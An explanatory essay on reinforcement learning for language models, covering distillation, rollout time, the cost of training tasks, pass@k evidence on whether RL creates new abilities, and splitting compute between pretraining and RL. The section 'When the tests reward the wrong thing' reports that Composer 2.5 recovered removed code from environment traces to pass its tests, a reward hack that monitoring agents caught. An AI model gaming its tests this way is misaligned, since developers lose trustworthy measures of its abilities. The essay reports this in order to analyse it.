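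Distillation gives feedback on every token. The student model writes a rollout, a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* says that RL, by contrast, teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout, regardless of the rollout's length. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 chip-hours of distillation, compared with 17,920 for RL.

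To get this tenfold saving, someone first has to train the teacher, and a developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. That developer can instead give a copy of the same model extra information, such as the correct solution, and use it as the teacher. *SRPO* (2026), which has a model learn from its own reflections, cites 10 to 100 times fewer training steps for distillation methods than for RL with a single final reward, though compute may not fall in proportion. The advantage may also shrink on long tasks. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a researcher's summary of a newer paper, describes the token-by-token signal as surprisingly brittle over long rollouts.

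Cursor used a better-informed teacher for Composer 2.5, but only at the points where the model went wrong:

1. Cursor picks a message in the rollout that could have been better, such as the call to a nonexistent tool, and constructs a short hint, such as a list of the available tools.
2. It inserts the hint at that point and has the same model compute its token probabilities again. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and valid ones more likely.
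3. It trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Ordinary RL continues on the whole rollout.

This method solves the credit-assignment problem for mistakes that are easy to locate. Cursor also used it for coding style and communication, but reports no comparison with and without hints, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The method probably helps less with a poor design decision that causes trouble 200 tool calls later, because the system that constructs the hint has to identify that decision as the source.

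### More chips do not make a rollout much faster

A model writes its tokens one after another and waits for each command it runs to finish. Published measurements of time per rollout on long engineering tasks are hard to find, so the table is based on three assumptions: the model writes 50 tokens a second, each training step starts only after its rollouts finish, and everything else takes no time.

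| Rollout length in tokens | Time per rollout | Time for 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 231 days |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 training steps. With million-token rollouts, a run of that many steps would take more than six years. Research engineering adds to the delay, because a task that includes a one-hour experiment takes at least an hour no matter how quickly the model writes.

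Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points out that training on month-long projects would give one bit of learning per month. That rate applies to a single rollout. A developer can run thousands at once and collect thousands of bits, but if it waits for all of them to finish, it can update the model only twelve times a year. It can update more often by using rollouts from older versions of the model, but according to the blog post that replies to Ord, RL on language models is very sensitive to outdated rollouts and can become unstable.

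### The supply and price of environments

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how a public project called SWE-rebench does this automatically for coding. It started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. These and other filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original number. Another project, SWE-smith, creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

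Automatic methods of creating tasks mostly produce bug fixes, which are far shorter than a research-engineering project. Longer and more varied tasks usually need people to create them. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, and put the price of a replica website for training agents at about $20,000. They believe buyers have even acquired defunct start-ups for their private code. By July, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues reported in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026) that leading developers would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. They add that Mechanize expects one good task a week from engineers who earn over $400,000 a year, which comes to nearly $8,000 in salary per task.

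At these prices, the tasks for a larger RL run can cost more than the compute. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24,667 tasks, using about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. That is enough compute for about 1,000 attempts at each task, at 100,000 tokens per attempt. The compute costs $6 million to $19 million at $2 per chip-hour and 3% to 10% utilisation on the chips that Denain and Wu assume. Buying all the tasks at $5,000 each would cost $123 million. DeepSeek avoided this expense by taking its tasks from GitHub, and a developer can reuse purchased tasks for several models.

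Mechanize expects compute to become the larger concern as rollouts grow. It values compute at the price of Grok 4's output, $15 per million tokens, so a 100,000-token rollout costs $1.50. It predicted that compute would reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year, and argues that cheap tasks would waste that compute. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the retail price is probably higher than what a developer pays to run its own chips. Still, a badly made task does waste all the rollouts run on it.

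Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Composer began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version. Kan and colleagues say that the only way to find out whether a task has the right difficulty is to have the model try it many times. Experts then spend much of their time making tasks harder, and the resulting tasks can be contrived. Some have instructions so detailed that a person could have done the work in the time it took to write them.

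### When the tests reward the wrong thing

A test gives useful information only if the model has to do the task to pass it. Cursor creates some of its synthetic tasks by removing a feature from working code and asking the model to rebuild it, with the original tests as the reward. As Composer 2.5 became more capable, it found increasingly sophisticated ways to recover the missing material from traces left in the environment. Cursor noticed this using monitoring agents, and warns that creating tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

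More training can turn a rare exploit into a common one. If a model finds a shortcut once in 10,000 rollouts, a run of 5,000 rollouts will probably never encounter it, but a run of 500,000 will encounter it about 50 times at that rate, and training makes the shortcut more likely after each success. Developers therefore need more reliable tests as they increase RL compute. People Epoch AI interviewed about RL environments consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key sign of quality, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. They also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality, mainly because it is difficult to manage a growing number of task builders and check their work.

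### What more compute can fix

A developer with more chips can run more rollouts, which makes up for the small amount of information in each and averages out some of the noise in credit assignment. RL is well suited to adding chips. Kan and colleagues note that Meta can spread RL across distant data centres fairly easily, whereas it may need to keep synchronised pretraining in one region. Developers can also use compute to increase the supply of tasks, by generating candidates and testing how hard they are.

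Without new tasks, extra compute soon stops helping, so Meta now has about 3,000 of its engineers building RL tasks full-time. If each engineer made one good task a week, they would produce about 150,000 a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic whom Kan and colleagues quote, thinks current algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data.

His view fits short tasks with reliable tests better than projects that take weeks. More engineers can write harder tasks and close loopholes, but a rollout that includes a week of experiments still takes a week. For such projects, developers need methods that let a model learn before the rollout ends, or evidence that practice on shorter tasks is enough.

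## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out those of the base model?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that RL makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones. Pretraining would then determine which tasks the model could learn to solve, and further RL would achieve little once the model reliably solved every task that its base model solved occasionally. Others think RL can build abilities that the base model lacks, so a developer could keep extending what the model can do without a new pretraining run. The usual test is to give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each task and compare their pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts.

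### The evidence that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL adds no new abilities. They compared RL-trained models released by other teams with the models those teams had started from. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the two coding models had 7 and 14 billion. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

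The researchers also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and testing it on those and on 821 held-out ones:

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
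| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 training steps, held-out pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps added only 3 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4 points. By the end, the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from overtraining on a small set.

Lists of the solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, an RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the smaller coding model solved 20, and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

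The larger coding model is a less clean test because it started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and some of that model's abilities may have come from R1's RL. Yue and colleagues find that imitating R1 raises a small model's pass@k well above its base model's, and conclude that distillation, unlike RL, can add abilities. But those abilities could have come from R1's RL or from R1's much larger base model, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

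### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Expected pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL raises the success rate on the easier one from 20% to 80% but lowers it on the harder one from 2% to 0.1%.

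| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | RL-trained model's pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

With one attempt, the RL-trained model looks almost four times as good as the base model, but with 64 attempts it looks much worse because it now rarely solves the harder problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to the small number of rollouts. A group of 8 rollouts on the harder problem contains no success 85% of the time, so RL can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right one. The paper's theory predicts losses mainly on problems the base model only just solves.

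RL may still be worth the compute in this example, because the base model needs 8 attempts at the easier problem to beat the RL-trained model's single attempt, and the user then needs a way to tell which attempt is right.

### What a large number of attempts can show

At large k, pass@k mostly measures how many problems a model solves more often than about once in k attempts, so it can't show that the model is incapable of solving the rest. The score can also stay the same while the model gains the ability to solve some problems and loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during RL, but as training went on, it increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems that it could solve before.

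When answers are short, a large k also lets models succeed by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues for this reason that comparisons at large k on mathematics confuse ability with chance.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was only guessing. They read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for 5 of 6 from AIME. Removing the AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning didn't change the pattern. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program has to pass all its tests. So guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole finding.

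A model is very unlikely to complete a long engineering task by luck, so if the tests are sound, one success in 256 attempts is good evidence of ability. But at $1.50 per 100,000-token rollout, the price Mechanize used, 256 attempts at each of 100 tasks cost about $38,000 per model. This may be why results from this many attempts are scarce for repository work.

### Experiments in which RL goes further

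Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published early evidence in 2025 that RL can create abilities, using a prolonged form of RL called ProRL. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, credit ProRL with extending what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to see how RL found a new strategy.

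Their own experiment uses a single kind of task. Manufactoria is a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and new puzzles to go with it, so no solution could have appeared in pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training then went as follows:

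1. With a pass-or-fail reward from the start, the model never got a useful signal and didn't improve.
2. With partial credit for each test passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, still with almost no complete solutions.
3. The researchers took a model trained with partial credit and switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps it solved under 1% of puzzles. Then its success rate jumped, and it ended near 100%.

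Anyone who had stopped training after 400 of those steps would have concluded that RL couldn't teach the task, and no scaling law fitted to those 400 steps would have predicted the jump.

The ability may not have been entirely new. The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,000. Each RL step made 768 rollouts, so RL may have found a solution that the base model already produced very rarely. The difference hardly matters to a developer, because a model that succeeds once in 4,000 attempts is useless for the task. The recipe also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution even with partial credit.

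### Combining skills the model already has

Much of a programmer's work consists of combining familiar operations, so several teams have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used artificial functions that transform a string of text. The model first learned each function separately by next-token training. RL on combinations then taught it to predict the results of combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more functions than any in the RL training. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills.

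The RL tasks had to involve combinations of functions. Yuan and colleagues report in their blog post on the work that RL on single functions improved only those functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate data-structure operations doesn't reliably help with tasks that combine them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary verifiable problems, joining pairs so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. Since the models could already solve many chains after RL on single problems, the gains reflect better use of existing skills more than a new ability.

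Other experiments suggest that models need fine-tuning on examples before RL can teach them to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems had no effect unless earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples, even though the model could do each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that with RL alone, a model never sampled a correct answer on chains of five string operations, even with twice the generation budget. After brief fine-tuning on examples, only 77% of which were correct, RL improved the model steadily. If the model used by Yuan and colleagues sometimes combined functions correctly by chance, RL would have had correct answers to reward, and their results would conflict with these less than they seem to.

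Programs may be easier to combine than mathematical arguments. Sun and colleagues used RL to train a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving boxes. The model then solved 60 to 70% of several kinds of problem that combined two features, compared with almost none before RL. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on separate skills often did not carry over to problems that combined them. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas a combined mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning. Even after RL, their model solved almost none of the simulation problems that needed a different approach, such as recognising a perfectly periodic motion.

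### How pretraining decides what RL can reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the base model learned in pretraining, which none of the experiments above did. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

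On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. These gains disappeared when the RL problems were well within the pretraining range or far beyond it.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of word problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL couldn't teach the model to solve problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, RL taught it to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, though the ones in the pretraining data had only two.

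They also divided a fixed budget between RL and continued pretraining on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving RL 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while giving it 80% worked better on longer problems. On the longer problems, continued pretraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. A base model that lacks some basic skill may therefore need continued pretraining before RL can help, but a small amount of narrow training can be enough.

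### Agents and long tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that acting in an environment over many turns might let a model escape the limits they had found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. They gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. It solved 77 before RL and 81 after, gaining five and losing one.

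The paper calls this a genuine expansion, but the difference is too small to support that. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, each model also solved three that the other missed. The comparison with imitation learning is more convincing. A copy fine-tuned on worked examples for the same training questions solved only 73 of the 100 problems. The RL-trained model solved nine that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

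In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied multi-turn programming, database queries, tool calls and a grid game. The RL-trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts increased, but their advantage shrank or reversed when each attempt was limited to a few turns. To find out why, the researchers compared the next actions of a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in the same situations. In programming, the RL-trained version chose the better action in only 47% of situations, but in 67% when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the action. After these mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

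Correcting more mistakes can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long task. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the attempt. A model that never corrects itself succeeds in 0.0035% of attempts, so its pass@256 is about 1%. If RL teaches it to correct half its mistakes, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts and its pass@256 is 80%. By the usual test, RL has created an ability, although the model may already have been able to make each correction before RL.

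The same arithmetic weakens another argument that RL adds nothing. On two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave a high average probability per token to the RL-trained model's answers. Averages per token hide differences that add up over a long attempt. On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that single actions by an RL-trained model had almost normal probabilities under the base model, but over a whole successful attempt the difference in log-probability grew to about 228, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹ if the logarithms are natural. The base model could still solve the same task with different wording, so this difference measures how much RL changed the model's behaviour, not what the base model can do.

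In repository work, a model may often be close to succeeding before RL. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, by a model that had not yet undergone RL. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of the attempts broke none of the existing behaviour that the tests covered. After RL, the model finished some of these tasks. The base model might also have finished them if it had tried more often, so the near-misses don't show whether RL created the ability.

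RL on repository tasks can also fail altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, and says the task "defeated us".

### Would the results hold at frontier budgets?

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short RL runs. The table compares three of the experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early run that is modest by current standards.

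| Run | Parameters | Rollouts in RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhai and colleagues, search | 7 billion | 16,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, Manufactoria | 4 billion | About 350,000 between the change of reward and the jump |
| Yue and colleagues, their own run | 7 billion | 460,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 5.3 million |

The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues are smaller still. Pretraining each one took about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. The finding that RL works best on problems just beyond the base model's range probably holds for large models, because it follows from how RL gets its signal. The 1% threshold may not hold, because 1% of a frontier model's pretraining data is hundreds of billions of tokens.

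Making the model bigger doesn't by itself remove the plateau. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on RL with a trillion-parameter model, found that early in training pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

More RL could help or hurt. In the run by Yue and colleagues, it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, but the Manufactoria model succeeded only after hundreds of steps without visible progress. A frontier developer can also keep adding harder tasks instead of repeating 2,000 problems 29 times. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a much larger scale would overtake the base model when both get many attempts at each problem.

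### When each view holds

When the base model can already solve most of the tasks within a few hundred attempts, RL mainly makes it produce those solutions more reliably. Standard mathematics and contest programming problems fit this description, and they supply most of the evidence for the sceptical view that RL only brings out abilities the base model already has. In these cases, a developer who wants the model to solve more kinds of problem needs a better base model or a stronger teacher model.

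RL can do more than bring out existing abilities when the base model has the component skills and the RL tasks require it to combine them in ways slightly beyond what it can usually do. Some rollouts must also earn a reward, whether by occasionally succeeding or with the help of partial credit or a little fine-tuning beforehand. If the model lacks the component skills or no rollout earns a reward, more RL compute does not help.

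Research engineering probably meets these conditions more often than contest mathematics does. Most of it combines familiar operations over many steps, tests can give partial credit, and recovering from errors matters a lot. RL could therefore make a model finish projects that its base model would never complete in any practical number of attempts. The experiments give much less reason to expect this for projects that require inventing a new method, since models still scored near zero after RL on problems that needed one.

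## How should a fixed budget be divided between the two?

A model needs enough pretraining to solve some tasks occasionally, and enough RL to solve them reliably. When a developer has a fixed amount of compute, spending more on one leaves less for the other. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the best final performance.

According to Shen and colleagues, earlier studies fitted scaling laws to pretraining and RL separately, but none measured how pretraining changes the returns to RL. Shen and colleagues measured this in small models that play chess, and found that the best RL share rose from about 20% to 28% of compute as the models grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its theoretical model the RL share rises and then falls as the budget grows.

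### A simple rule

A simplified calculation, which is not a published result, shows what the best split depends on. Suppose each tenfold step in pretraining compute P adds b points to a model's score, and each tenfold step in RL compute R adds g points:

score = constant + b × log₁₀ P + g × log₁₀ R, where P + R = C

One more FLOP of pretraining then raises the score in proportion to b / P, and one more FLOP of RL in proportion to g / R. If these amounts differ, the developer can do better by moving compute to the stage with the larger one. At the best split they are equal, so R / P = g / b, and the RL share of the budget is:

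R / C = g / (b + g)

Ord estimates that two tenfold increases in pretraining compute improve a model about as much as six tenfold increases in RL compute. In this formula, that makes b three times g and the RL share 25%.

A developer who gets the split moderately wrong needs only a little more total compute to match the best split. The table keeps the ratio of 3 to 1 and shows how much more the developer needs at other splits.

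| RL share of the budget | Extra compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |

On these numbers, developers had a lot to gain from more RL before September 2024, when post-training used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Raising that ratio from 10% to 25% brings a much smaller gain.

The formula still gives RL 25% of the budget if the developer counts it in money. If RL costs two to seven times as much per FLOP as pretraining, that 25% buys 5 to 14% of the total FLOP.

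The rule assumes that b and g are constant and that neither stage affects the returns to the other. The chess experiments show that both assumptions are wrong.

### Chess as a testbed

Measuring the split directly takes many training runs with different amounts of both stages, which is too expensive with large language models. In chess, a model with a few million parameters can learn to play, a program can check every move, and researchers can control exactly what goes into pretraining. Shen and colleagues copied the usual stages of training:

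1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token in human games from Lichess, an online chess site. Four tokens describe each move, and the whole vocabulary has 81 tokens.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on 33,000 puzzles with worked reasoning. The reasoning contains no words. It lists several ways the game could continue, and the answer follows.
3. **RL.** The model attempts about 62,000 other puzzles. It gets a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

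The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran RL on four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million), starting from different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of size and starting point. Each RL run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps, with 2,048 rollouts per step. The longest runs had about 10 million rollouts, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and went through the puzzles about 20 times.

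### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

Most of the runs ended before performance levelled off, so Shen and colleagues could not fit the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues use. They fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis to each run and then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predict the line. The result is a joint law for both stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

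- R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty after RL.
- L is the pretraining loss on human games.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP.
- f(L) is the pass rate the model reaches at the reference level.
- g(N, T) is the gain per tenfold step of RL compute. It corresponds to g in the simple rule, but here it depends on pretraining.

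Pretraining enters the law twice. A lower loss raises the score the model reaches with a given amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and score has a size of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. The fitted curve is roughly f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L), which gives the following pass rates:

| Pretraining loss | Pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
| --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
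| 0.45 | 43% |
| 0.41 (estimated floor) | 68% |

Small differences in loss therefore become large differences in the score after RL. The last row is an extrapolation to a model with unlimited pretraining.

More pretraining also makes RL improve the model faster. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens add 1.6 to 1.9 points to that gain, and ten times as many parameters add 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which runs the fit includes.

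The evidence for this second effect is weaker. On the easiest puzzles, some of the best-pretrained models improved slowly because they had almost nothing left to learn, so the researchers treat the pattern as a local trend. They also tested the whole law by predicting the runs of each model size from the runs of the other sizes. The typical error was 2.4 points across the four sizes, but it was 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one larger than every model used to predict it.

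Both effects also appeared outside chess. The researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL on mathematics problems from several checkpoints during pretraining. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster. However, the researchers tested only one model size and did not estimate the best split between pretraining and RL for it.

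*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. With the same RL compute, larger models reached a lower test loss and learned more efficiently. A developer can't work out from this result how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL, because the comparison leaves out the extra compute used to pretrain the larger models.

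### The best split in chess

For each model size and total budget, Shen and colleagues compared stopping pretraining early, which leaves more compute for RL, with pretraining for longer. In the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute used for RL in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Extra RL did not make up for weak pretraining when the budget was small, but at larger budgets additional pretraining helped less and less, and RL became the better use of compute.

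The researchers then used the joint law to score combinations they had not trained, covering 13 model sizes and 260 budgets, with about 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does.

The simple rule helps to explain the rise. As the loss approaches its floor, each tenfold step of pretraining lowers it by less, so b eventually shrinks. g grows with the number of pretraining tokens, and both changes raise g / (b + g). A range of RL shares around the best split gives nearly the same predicted score, as in the table for the simple rule.

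The 25% from Ord's ratio falls inside the range from chess, but this is weak support for either number. Rough agreement is easy to get because the formula turns very different estimates into similar percentages. If the 1,000,000-fold increase behind Ord's ratio were 90,000-fold, the share would be 29%, and if it were 9,000,000-fold, the share would be 22%. If better training methods instead doubled the RL slope, the share would be 40%. The chess shares also range from 5% to 32%, so a single number had a good chance of falling among them. Ord's ratio combines mathematics scores with older estimates for pretraining, and nothing suggests that chess puzzles should have the same ratio.

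The percentages from chess also depend on how compute is counted. Shen and colleagues count 10 FLOP per parameter per token of RL. Under the usual count of 8, a split with 28% for RL becomes one with 24%. RL's share of chip-hours would probably be much higher. They report that 2,000 RL steps of the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Even if every rollout had its maximum length, those steps would have used only about 1% of the arithmetic the chips could have done in that time.

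A software error may have raised the RL share for the smallest models. Fine-tuning used longer sequences than pretraining, but the researchers' code did not adjust how the model represents token positions to account for the extra length. Fixing this improved fine-tuning results, especially for small models. Some of the RL compute in the main experiments may therefore have gone into compensating for the error.

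### Why the best split depends on the number of attempts

All of these shares maximise pass@1. For pass@16, Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining was often a better use of compute than more RL. In the three larger models, pass@16 barely changed during RL and sometimes fell slightly.

This matters for research engineering because developers can often use tests to pick out a successful attempt. A developer that lets a model try 16 ways of speeding up a program and keeps the fastest one that works benefits from a high pass@16, so it should probably put more of its budget into pretraining than the pass@1 results suggest. Pass@1 matters much more when a model works alone for hours on a single attempt.

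To find out why the two measures diverge, the researchers compared the probabilities a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

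One hard puzzle shows both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After fine-tuning and 750 steps of RL, the right move was the most probable, but a different wrong move also had a high probability. Such changes are more than a uniform sharpening of the model's preferences. Raising all the move probabilities to a common power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the models before and after RL.

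RL also made the model consider more candidate moves and choose better ones, but the model looked no further ahead and rarely found all of a long solution. If the same happens in software work, RL on short tasks would improve individual decisions more than long plans. Chess puzzles are too different from software work to establish this.

Fine-tuning may partly explain why pass@16 hardly improved. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied RL at several points during pretraining, both with and without fine-tuning first. RL widened the range of the model's answers when applied directly to the base model, and narrowed it only when applied after fine-tuning. Every chess model was fine-tuned before RL, so the chess results can't show what RL would have done alone. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, however,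 because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall when they ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model.

Bansal and colleagues also found that RL works very early in pretraining, and that from an early stage it often matches fine-tuning followed by RL. This is compatible with the chess result that starting RL early brings limited gains, because the two studies compare different things. RL can improve an early model a lot and still be a worse use of compute than more pretraining.

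The same study also found that, on harder problems, including more relevant data in pretraining did more for the success of RL than making the model larger. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore get more from RL without changing the split, by pretraining on text closer to the tasks it will later use for RL.

### A model in which the RL share falls again

Patel and colleagues use a system simple enough to describe with equations. In pretraining, a linear network is trained on random data and learns which directions in the data carry useful information. This network is then frozen, and a one-layer network uses its output to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, six in the allocation results. In supervised fine-tuning, the one-layer network gets a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if all six decisions are right.

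An untrained model gets each decision right half the time by guessing, so it earns a reward in only 1 of 64 episodes. At 80% accuracy per decision, it earns a reward in 26% of episodes. RL therefore starts with a long plateau, which some fine-tuning beforehand shortens. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same effect on school mathematics. Without fine-tuning, its reward initially stayed near zero.

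Pretraining sets a minimum error that neither fine-tuning nor RL can get below, because they can't recover information that the frozen network discards. This minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

When the researchers optimised pretraining, fine-tuning and RL together, pretraining got the largest share of compute. The RL share grew with the budget at first and then shrank. At a fixed budget, more label errors shifted compute from fine-tuning to RL. With perfect labels, fine-tuning was the best use of the compute left after pretraining.

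The two studies agree about small budgets, where a weak starting point makes RL inefficient. They differ about what happens later, and their assumptions explain much of the difference:

- **Fine-tuning.** Shen and colleagues give every model the same fine-tuning, so only pretraining and RL compete for the rest of the budget. For Patel and colleagues, fine-tuning competes with RL. More of it also improves the final result of RL, so a larger budget for the two stages favours fine-tuning when pretraining is fixed.
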